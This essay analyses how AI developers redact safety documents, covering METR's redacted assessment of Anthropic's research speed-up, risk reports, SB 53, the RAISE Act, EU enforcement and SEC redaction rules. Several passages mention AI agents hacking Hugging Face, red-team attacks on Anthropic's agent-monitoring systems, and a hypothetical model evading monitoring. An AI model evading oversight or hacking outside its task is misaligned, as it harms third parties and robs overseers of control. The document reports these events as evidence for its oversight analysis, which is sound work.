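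METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. California's lawmakers anticipated this problem when they required developers to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows.

The redacted material includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent more acceleration. Readers can't see the analysis behind this conclusion, which may be the most important one for anyone trying to predict the next year of AI development.

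### What readers could still conclude

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence for this is open to readers. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

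Anthropic allowed METR to publish some results for unreleased models. These results make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that it did.

The redacted evidence probably made METR more confident that the speed-up was real without establishing how large it was. The range that METR considered unsurprising, 1.3 to 3, is hardly narrower than the range from the benchmarks alone, although the two don't measure quite the same thing. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Wider access is most useful for evidence like this, because another reader might find a better interpretation.

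Readers are less able to judge what caused the speed-up, because they can't see some of the evidence METR used to choose between explanations. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but it considered other causes, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

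Readers can see some of the weakest evidence, such as informal polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. Brinsa notes that METR gave these polls very little weight, and quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The public version still supported an important conclusion. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets a threshold in its safety policy if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from the public report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to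 have crossed this threshold already. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models.

Cotra could also draw on years of knowing how her colleagues work, which most readers can't. Anthropic's agreement with the findings gives those readers some reassurance, because the company has seen all the evidence. But Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, so it has little reason to dispute a report that its progress has doubled.

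### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's policy also calls for periodic risk reports. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, includes a section on "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to that policy. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report and gave METR a private version.

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the private report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

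The other part concerned AI's effect on research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the main assessment and drew on the same access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models, as they stood on 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review describes every redaction that mattered to these conclusions.

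The public and private versions gave different impressions of how close Anthropic was to a twofold speed-up from AI. In public, the company reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

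The public sentence accurately gave Anthropic's best estimate but left out the company's doubt about it. That doubt mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at about that level, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that the company was safely below it. Anthropic could have added "though we may be wrong about this" without helping a competitor.

### What the law required

SB 53's redaction clause doesn't cover METR's assessments because they are neither frameworks nor transparency reports. METR doesn't develop frontier models, and no law required Anthropic to give it access. Anthropic therefore didn't have to limit its redactions to the clause's five grounds, explain them, or keep the redacted text for five years.

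METR could tell readers about the redactions because it had negotiated the right to do so. Its notice would probably have met the standard in California's SB 53, since it gave Anthropic's reason and described the missing evidence. METR also told readers which conclusions depended on that evidence, though SB 53 doesn't require this. In most cases, Anthropic's reason would probably fit the law's trade secret ground.

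SB 53 doesn't require periodic risk reports like Anthropic's, but large developers must follow their published frameworks. A developer that promises risk reports in its framework could therefore break the law by not publishing them. Large developers must also summarize some of the same assessments, either in a transparency report for a new model or in a confidential summary for OES.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban isn't limited to documents the law requires, so it could apply to a voluntary risk report. It probably wouldn't apply to the sentence about a factor of two, which the act's good-faith protection should cover.

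The table lists the documents in order of date. All of them were voluntary in the sense that no statute specifically required them.

| Date | Document | What the company redacted | What readers learned about it | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | METR's evaluation of GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Checklist details, reasoning extracts, background on an interim report | The subjects, and that conclusions didn't change | Sato |
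| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | Marked passages | METR found them justified on balance | METR |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's risk report, section on AI research | No specific redactions put to METR | Some evidence appeared only in summary | METR |
| February to March 2026 | Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Parts of the public version | METR read the full text and discussed the redactions | METR |
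| February to March 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Nothing more of importance, except where noted | A statement at the start | METR |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | Parts of the public version | A section on the scope of redactions | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | METR's review of that report's misalignment section | Nothing | Anthropic had a veto and didn't use it | Jurkovic and colleagues |
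| November 2026 | METR's review of that report's section on AI research | Any non-public details Anthropic chose | A description of each important redaction | METR |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic's research | Most of the most informative evidence | The reason, and a table of the important evidence | METR |

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for withholding information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. The company's approach is to let evaluators see this information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company has given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal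 tools, but can still require some redactions.

The first reason is strong when a company hasn't fixed a weakness. In March 2026, METR announced that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A complete public account could have helped an intruder, or a future model trained on it. But this reason doesn't justify complete silence about safeguards. The public version of Anthropic's August report has an appendix on internal monitoring, including a section on the monitoring's important limitations.

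The second reason mattered most in November. It is partly about safety, since helping every developer move faster could be dangerous if AI is already advancing too quickly to control. Withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted, because the same redaction serves both. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

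Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full METR report. Pip White, who runs the company's UK and Ireland business, refused in a reply on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

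Byrne replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's stated grounds make a weak case for refusing Byrne's request, because a competitor can't speed up by using a document it never sees, and Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR. The company could still argue that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole an access key for public models from METR and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The risk of a leak is a reason to agree on strict conditions, such as letting a few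 committee members read the report in a secure room.

Other critics want more of the evidence to be public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in September that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict shouldn't settle the matter. Outsiders should be able to trust evaluators' honesty without having to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. Cotra said publishing the evidence would also let companies copy each other's safety methods, bring in scientists who don't profit from faster progress, and help the public distinguish good evaluators from those that are merely friendly to the companies.

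Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. When METR investigated the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Her argument is strongest for safety methods, which nearly everyone wants competitors to learn. It is harder to apply to evidence about research speed, because a detailed account of why a company is moving faster could help competitors do the same.

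Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if Anthropic wouldn't have allowed the investigation otherwise. This is a fair defense of a first attempt, but it gets weaker each time a company repeats the arrangement, because by then the evaluator and the public know roughly what the company can safely release.

### What the sample leaves out

Nine documents, most of them about one company, can't show how often developers redact or whether they usually have good reasons. Anthropic appears so often because it writes long reports and lets an outsider comment on them. A company that published two vague pages would have nothing to redact and wouldn't appear in the table, so the table isn't a ranking of secrecy.

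The record is also biased toward reviews that companies allowed METR to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and if a company has ever used such a veto, the public may never have heard about it. METR's later terms reduce this problem by letting METR disclose that redactions exist, even when it can't disclose what they contain.

Marked redactions don't show how much a company left out without marking it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the August report for disclosing many unflattering facts that Anthropic could have kept to itself, but only on the assumption that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". He had no way to check this, but METR could compare the public and private versions, which is how readers found out about the missing doubt over the factor of two.

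## Who can challenge a redaction

Under California's and New York's AI laws, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for an unjustified redaction. In the EU, the AI Office can press a signatory that publishes too little, but it would struggle to fine a company for that alone. Developers can also argue in court that a state can't force them to disclose the information at all.

No agency has to approve a redaction in advance, so any challenge comes after the developer has published the document.

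### Is an over-redacted document "compliant"?

The California and New York acts both penalize a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document" when required, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Neither act lists a bad redaction as an offense, so an attorney general who objects to one would normally have to argue that the document isn't compliant or that it misleads readers.

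The first argument is strong if the developer redacted something the act required it to publish. For example, a framework must describe how the developer sets its risk thresholds. If the developer redacts that description without a valid ground, the framework lacks required content. The redaction clause doesn't excuse the omission, because it permits only necessary redactions.

The argument is weaker when the redacted detail is more than the act requires. A transparency report needs only summaries of risk assessments, so a company could redact a test score for a reason the act doesn't allow and still publish an adequate summary. The company would argue that it had published everything required. The attorney general could answer that a document with a forbidden redaction doesn't comply, whatever else it contains. Both readings are plausible, and no court has chosen between them.

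| What a large developer does wrong | Does the penalty section cover it? |
|---|---|
| Redacts required content without a valid ground | Probably, as a failure to publish a compliant document |
| Redacts optional detail without a valid ground | Uncertain |
| Leaves out the explanation of a redaction | Probably, because the act requires one in the published document |
| Writes a misleading summary around a redaction | Yes, if the statement is material and the good-faith defense doesn't apply |
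| Deletes the redacted text before five years have passed | Uncertain, because the section doesn't mention retention |

### Penalties and who can seek them

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

The acts don't specify how to count violations. Ten bad redactions in one report might count as ten violations, or as one, since the offense is failing to publish a compliant document. The maximum penalty for ten violations would be $10 million in California and $28 million in New York, if a New York court treated the last nine as subsequent violations. Even these sums are small for the largest companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so it would probably worry more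 about the publicity.

The penalty sections also don't mention court orders to publish the redacted text. To get one, an attorney general would have to use an older law, such as section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law or California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices.

Smaller frontier developers appear to fall outside the penalties. The redaction rules and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk apply to every frontier developer, but the penalty sections name only large ones, those with more than $500 million in revenue. This matters little for redactions, because a smaller developer's transparency report contains only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. It matters more for misleading statements, because a well-funded laboratory could train a very dangerous model before earning much money and mislead people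 about the risks without facing a penalty under either act. The older state laws could still apply, although California's unfair competition penalty is only $2,500 per violation.

Citizens can't sue under the RAISE Act, which expressly creates no "private right of action". California's act has no such provision, but only the Attorney General can recover its penalties. Someone who lost money because of an unlawful redaction might have a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base such a claim on a federal banking statute even though Congress had removed their right to sue under the statute itself. But few readers of a safety report will have lost money because of it. A business that bought access to a model in reliance on a misleading report would have a better chance than a researcher who only wanted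 to know the test score.

### When a redaction misleads

The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that the main securities antifraud rule covers half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they omit important facts, but not pure silence. The state AI acts also prohibit false or misleading "statements", so a court would probably make a similar distinction.

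Consider this invented passage from a transparency report:

> Two outside teams tested whether the model could evade our monitoring. The first team found no way to do so. [Redacted: the second team's findings, removed to protect cybersecurity.]

Even if the second team did find a way, the passage is probably not misleading, because readers can see that half the evidence is missing. But adding "This testing confirmed that our monitoring is reliable" would be misleading, because that sentence describes all the evidence and the redaction hides the part that contradicts it.

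An unmarked omission is riskier for the developer than a marked one. If the report mentioned only the first team, readers would have no warning that a second one existed. The ban on misleading statements therefore partly makes up for the redaction clause's failure to require developers to explain what they leave out of a summary.

The statement must also be about catastrophic risk from a frontier developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. For large developers, it can also be about whether they follow their frameworks. A notice that falsely labels an alarming test result a trade secret might qualify because it conceals how the company is managing a risk, but the company would say the notice was only about the redaction. The acts don't define "materially", but courts usually ask whether the information would have mattered to a reasonable reader.

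A developer has a defense if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The defense should cover a company that relied on a careful test and later learned the test was faulty, but it might not cover an executive who sincerely called a model harmless without reading the testers' report.

The defense doesn't cover the redaction itself. A developer that honestly but wrongly believed it had to remove a passage could still have published a noncompliant document, though its honesty should reduce the penalty.

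### What the AI Office can do about a thin summary

If a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice cuts too much from its public summary, it breaks a voluntary commitment but doesn't necessarily violate the AI Act. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a formal request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. Article 101 doesn't list breaches of the Code, and Article 55, which covers the most advanced models, doesn't mention public summaries.

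The Commission would probably have to show that publishing too little left a systemic risk inadequately reduced before it could fine a company over a summary. This could happen if a model was unusually good at finding software flaws, the summary didn't mention it, and hospitals that could have patched their systems didn't know to do so. The Commission would find this much harder to show if the summary was merely vague.

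If a signatory ignores the Code's measure on summaries, the AI Office can still ask it for other proof that it complies with Article 55. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so a company that has kept them can expect a smaller one.

The AI Office would probably begin by asking why the public summary omits something in the full Model Report. If the company gave a misleading answer to a formal request, the Commission could fine it for that without proving that the summary increased any risk. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be 3 percent of that, or €600 million, far above the American penalties. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and can then ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce it.

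Article 89 gives businesses that build products on a model the right to complain to the AI Office about an infringement. It doesn't give ordinary readers the same right, although anyone can write to the office.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have announced any such fine by early December. It had said that during the Code's first year it would treat signatories that didn't yet meet every commitment as acting in good faith.

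### Enforcement up to December 2026

No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. The best-known complaints come from outside government and are about missing assessments and broken promises, not redactions.

The first allegation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026).

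In a more detailed complaint in September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra contained no such ratings. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control.

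OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the other document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

If OpenAI never rated the models, it seems to have broken its own framework, and if it rated them privately, it should have summarized the results in its transparency reports. OpenAI could still argue that its existing tests served the same purpose as the ratings, but that argument would be easier to accept for hacking than for loss of control.

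The Midas Project could make its case without seeing secret documents because it compared a public promise with a public report. That method works much less well for redactions. If OpenAI had written "[Redacted: loss-of-control rating, removed to protect cybersecurity]", outsiders would have known a rating existed but could only have guessed whether the stated reason was true.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, though over its loss of control of AI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July rather than over a redaction. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 didn't cover the incident and that the law's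 author, Senator Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake.

The older laws have advantages for the state. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices likely to deceive the public, and a company's good faith is no defense. The state can also seek an order requiring the company to change its behavior. An attorney general who found a misleading redaction might therefore sue under this law instead of SB 53, or under both.

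The complaint also shows that redactions can obstruct an investigation. It alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. SB 53's redaction clause wouldn't justify these redactions, because it covers only published documents. A company can have other grounds for withholding material from a subpoena, such as legal privilege. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to, and that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

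New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November, before the RAISE Act takes effect. The unit will lead enforcement of the act and provide technical expertise to other investigations, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will run the unit, and EconoTimes reported that hiring was underway. The unit will also work on chatbots and suicide, children's online safety, digital scams and intimate images made with AI. Because these subjects directly affect many more New Yorkers, the unit may have little time to examine redactions.

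### Enforcement by tip

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and will probably catch only fairly egregious violations. The group wants independent verification. It also points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework.

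One reply is that many laws work this way. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, and consumer protection agencies depend heavily on complaints. SB 53 also produces better tips than most laws, because it requires companies to publish promises that journalists and groups like the Midas Project can check. Employees can report what outsiders can't see, and the threat of a tip may itself deter a company. The OpenAI suit shows that the state can act within months of a public incident.

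The reply is convincing for broken promises but not for redactions. Outsiders could notice missing risk ratings, and a hacked company could report an attack, but nobody outside the developer can tell that a well-labeled redaction hides a failed test. To find out, an attorney general would need an employee's tip or an independent audit. Tax authorities also select some returns at random for audit, but neither state requires random checks of redacted reports.

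Audits would fill much of this gap, and both Illinois and California are preparing for them. A cheaper option is for an attorney general to choose a few redactions each year and ask developers to justify them confidentially. Neither act clearly requires developers to cooperate, but they might do so to avoid a formal investigation.

### Developers' property argument

A developer that objects to disclosure can challenge the law itself. Its first argument is that publishing a trade secret takes the developer's property without the payment the Fifth Amendment requires.

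In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide case Hattingh relies on, the Supreme Court considered the nature of the government's action, its economic effect and whether it upset the company's reasonable expectations. The last factor decided the case, so publication could be a taking only for the data Monsanto had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Monsanto had submitted its later data knowing it might be published, in exchange for permission to sell its products.

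A developer would prefer to rely on *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, in order of quantity, and let officials publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. The companies had spent heavily to keep their recipes secret. A federal appeals court blocked the law as an unconstitutional taking, although the judges in the majority disagreed about the reasons. The lead opinion held that permission to sell a legal product wasn't enough in exchange for the recipes. It also gave weight to the fact that the state could publish the lists without proving that disclosure would improve public health.

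The two cases leave an AI law without a redaction clause in an uncertain position. The state would cite *Monsanto* to argue that a company that releases a model after the law takes effect has accepted its terms. The company would cite *Philip Morris* to argue that the state can't make it give up a valuable secret just to do business. *Philip Morris* isn't binding in California or New York, because the federal appeals court that decided it covers neither state.

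A redaction clause avoids most of the dispute over whether the state has taken a developer's trade secrets, because the developer can remove them before publication. A claim could still arise if the state wrongly rejected a trade secret redaction, or if the required explanation revealed the secret, though the limit on how much a developer must explain should make that rare.

The clause doesn't cover confidential filings, but a secret usually keeps its value if only a few officials can read it. A state would be in a weaker position if it demanded full frameworks without reliably protecting them from public-records requests.

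### The compelled-speech argument

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), laws that require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell normally need only be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. A law that makes a company express opinions on a controversial subject usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

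In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California applied strict scrutiny to a state transparency law. The law made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. California's stated aim of transparency didn't save the law. The state later settled and agreed not to enforce these reporting requirements.

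SB 53 is easier to defend. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is closer to a product safety test than to an opinion about hate speech, and each developer writes its own framework and thresholds. However, the same court also ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) against a California law that made online businesses write reports on the risk of exposing children to harmful material. A developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to give an opinion on a disputed question, such as whether AI might escape human control. The state could answer that the children's law pushed businesses to restrict lawful speech, while SB 53 is about weapons, crimes and loss of control.

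A redaction clause helps the state less against the compelled-speech argument than against the property argument. It counts in the law's favor under either test because it makes the duty less burdensome and shows that the state isn't demanding more than it needs. But it doesn't let a developer redact a risk assessment just because the developer objects to giving an opinion. The clause also compels a little more speech, because the developer must explain each redaction. These explanations are short and factual, so they should usually satisfy the *Zauderer* test.

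### xAI's suit over training data

xAI has already made both arguments against another California law, AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of the data they used for training. It covers systems released since January 2022 and lists 12 kinds of information, such as the sources of the data and whether it includes copyrighted works, but it has no general exception for trade secrets.

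xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked the court to declare it unconstitutional and permanently bar its enforcement, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The complaint calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Sokhansanj, writing for LawAI, considers the law modest but the case worth following, because companies could use the same arguments against other AI transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sue and published their summaries.

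In March 2026, the district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, mainly because xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the law would expose them. xAI appealed, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, joined a brief supporting the law. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI also filed a suit on 9 April challenging Colorado's AI Act on constitutional grounds.

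A victory for xAI on trade secrets would do little damage to SB 53, because the law lets developers redact trade secrets. It would mostly discourage lawmakers from removing that ground for redaction. A victory on compelled speech would threaten SB 53 more, because other developers could then argue that California can't require safety summaries either, and being allowed to redact the summaries wouldn't resolve that objection.

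## How the SEC handles redacted exhibits

No agency approves redactions in advance under the AI laws, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did so for business contracts for decades. Companies that sell shares to the public must publish their important contracts, but the SEC lets them redact parts of the text. Until 2019, a company normally had to apply for permission. Now it can usually redact first and justify itself only if the SEC's staff ask.

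California and New York also let companies redact first, so it is useful to know what happened when the SEC stopped requiring permission.

### Which contracts companies must publish

Item 601 of Regulation S-K, in the SEC's *Subpart 229.600*, lists the documents that a company must attach to its filings as exhibits. They include every material contract outside the company's ordinary business. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company doesn't have to file most ordinary contracts, but it must file any on which its business substantially depends, such as an agreement to sell most of its products to a single customer.

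A company doesn't need to redact a contract if it decides it doesn't have to file it. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a recent case. SpaceX sells computing power to Anthropic under a contract worth about $15 billion a year, and SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. When SpaceX registered its shares, the SEC's staff cited Item 601 and asked whether the company had considered filing the contract.

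Companies can also leave out a contract's schedules (its attachments) if the schedules contain nothing material to investors. But the company must list what each omitted schedule contains and give SEC staff a copy on request. The AI laws have no equivalent requirement for details that a developer leaves out of a summary.

### The older route: permission first

The older procedure, called confidential treatment, comes from two rules. Rule 406 covers documents that register new shares, and Rule 24b-2 covers regular reports and other filings under the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019), which its staff last updated in 2024, sets out the steps:

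1. The company publishes the contract without the confidential passages. It marks each gap and states there that it has filed the missing text separately with the SEC.
2. It sends the SEC a paper application with a complete copy of the contract, in which it identifies those passages.
3. In the application, it names the exemption in the federal Freedom of Information Act that would let the SEC withhold the text, explains in detail why investors don't need it, and justifies how long it should stay secret. It also agrees that the SEC may share the text with Congress and other agencies.
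4. The staff check whether the company has removed anything material, or anything that it doesn't really keep private. If it has, they ask for a narrower redaction.
5. If the staff are satisfied, the SEC grants the application in an order that it posts with the company's other filings. Otherwise, the company can withdraw the application or risk a refusal.

The redacted text stays secret while the SEC reviews the company's request for confidentiality. Under Rule 24b-2 (*Nondisclosure of information filed with the Commission and with any exchange*), the company can ask the commissioners to review a refusal. If it doesn't give notice within five days that it will do so, or if it loses, the SEC releases the text. The SEC can also reconsider an order later, for example when a journalist requests the document.

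Before an SEC order allowing redactions expires, the company can publish the full contract or apply for more time, using a short form if the order is less than three years old. If the order is older than that, the company can instead switch to the newer procedure. A company therefore has to reconsider old redactions if the contract still matters, whereas California and New York never require a developer to restore a redacted passage in an old transparency report.

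The older route still exists, and for a few kinds of filing it is the only one. Most companies no longer use it.

### The 2019 change: redact first

In March 2019, the SEC (2019) adopted amendments meant to make filings easier to read and discourage immaterial disclosure. One of them, Item 601(b)(10)(iv), lets a company redact information from a material contract without applying for permission. Under the current version, the information must be immaterial and the company must "customarily and actually" treat it as private or confidential.

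The company marks the contract as redacted in its exhibit list and puts a prominent notice on the first page. The notice states that the company left out certain information because it is not material and is of a type the company treats as private or confidential. Brackets mark where text is missing.

Suppose a battery maker gets most of its revenue from one carmaker and files this invented clause:

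> The Customer will pay $[\*\*\*] per battery and may cancel this Agreement if more than [\*\*\*] percent of batteries fail within a year.

The battery maker could probably redact the price if its accounts already show what it earns from the contract. Redacting the failure rate would be harder to justify. If 4 percent of its batteries fail and the carmaker can cancel at 5 percent, an investor would certainly want to know, so the company would have to publish the figure even if it had always kept it secret.

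The SEC's staff don't automatically see the redacted text, but if they ask, the company must promptly give them the full contract and its reasons for considering the text immaterial and private. According to the law firm Skadden (2024), the staff may then send a letter asking the company to justify the extent of its redactions. If its reasons are inadequate, the SEC can make it publish the text in an amended filing.

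Companies can ask the SEC to keep the unredacted copy of an exhibit confidential during the review and to return or destroy it afterwards. According to an article on the legal website Mondaq, the SEC publishes the staff's first request and the letter that closes the review, but not the staff's comments on the redactions or the company's replies.

SEC staff have the most influence when a company wants to sell new shares, because it can't complete the sale until its registration statement takes effect. Mondaq's article advises companies to settle questions about redacted exhibits before asking the SEC to set the statement's effective date. The AI Office has no such advantage when a company releases a model.

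In 2019, the SEC insisted that it was changing the procedure, not what companies could redact, as Skadden (2020) points out. Commissioner Robert Jackson disagreed with the change because he expected companies to feel freer to redact what they liked, according to Holmes, Moloney and Titera (2019). Both could be right, since a company that doesn't expect anyone to read the full text may apply the same test more loosely.

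### *Argus Leader* and the end of the competitive-harm test

The 2019 rule originally had a stricter second condition. A company could redact immaterial information only if publishing it would probably harm the company competitively. The condition followed how courts had interpreted the Freedom of Information Act since the 1970s. The act lets agencies withhold "confidential" commercial information, and most courts required proof that disclosure would substantially harm a company's competitive position.

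The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in June 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store in the country received from food stamps. A trial court ordered the department to release the figures because it found that releasing them would cause the stores little competitive harm. The department decided not to appeal, so a grocery trade association did.

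The Supreme Court ruled for the grocers, reasoning that "confidential" ordinarily means private or secret. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Three justices would have kept a requirement that disclosure cause genuine harm, because otherwise a company could make almost any information confidential by keeping it secret.

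The decision was about government records, but the SEC had borrowed its redaction test from the law on those records. In November 2020, the SEC replaced the test's competitive-harm condition with the Court's wording on whether information is treated as private. It kept the ban on redacting material information. Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* describes the change.

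Suppose the battery maker's contract also requires it to pay the hotel bills of the carmaker's inspectors. A rival would gain nothing from knowing this, so the battery maker could not have redacted the term under the competitive-harm test. It can now do so if it normally keeps such terms private and the bills are too small to matter to investors.

The SEC's confidentiality test is therefore broader than the trade secret ground in California and New York, since the information doesn't need to have any value as a secret. It resembles the "confidential or proprietary information" ground that trade groups wanted in California. The SEC's broad test does less harm because companies can't redact material information. California and New York let a developer redact a trade secret however important it is.

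*Argus Leader* may also affect AI documents more directly. If California shares a developer's incident report with a federal agency, the agency can refuse to release the commercial information in it without proving that disclosure would cause competitive harm.

### Do companies hide bad news?

A company can misuse a redaction to hide a bad contract from its shareholders. In 2015, for example, the financial news site TheStreet questioned redactions by SolarCity, a solar panel company, and speculated that the missing information was unfavorable to investors.

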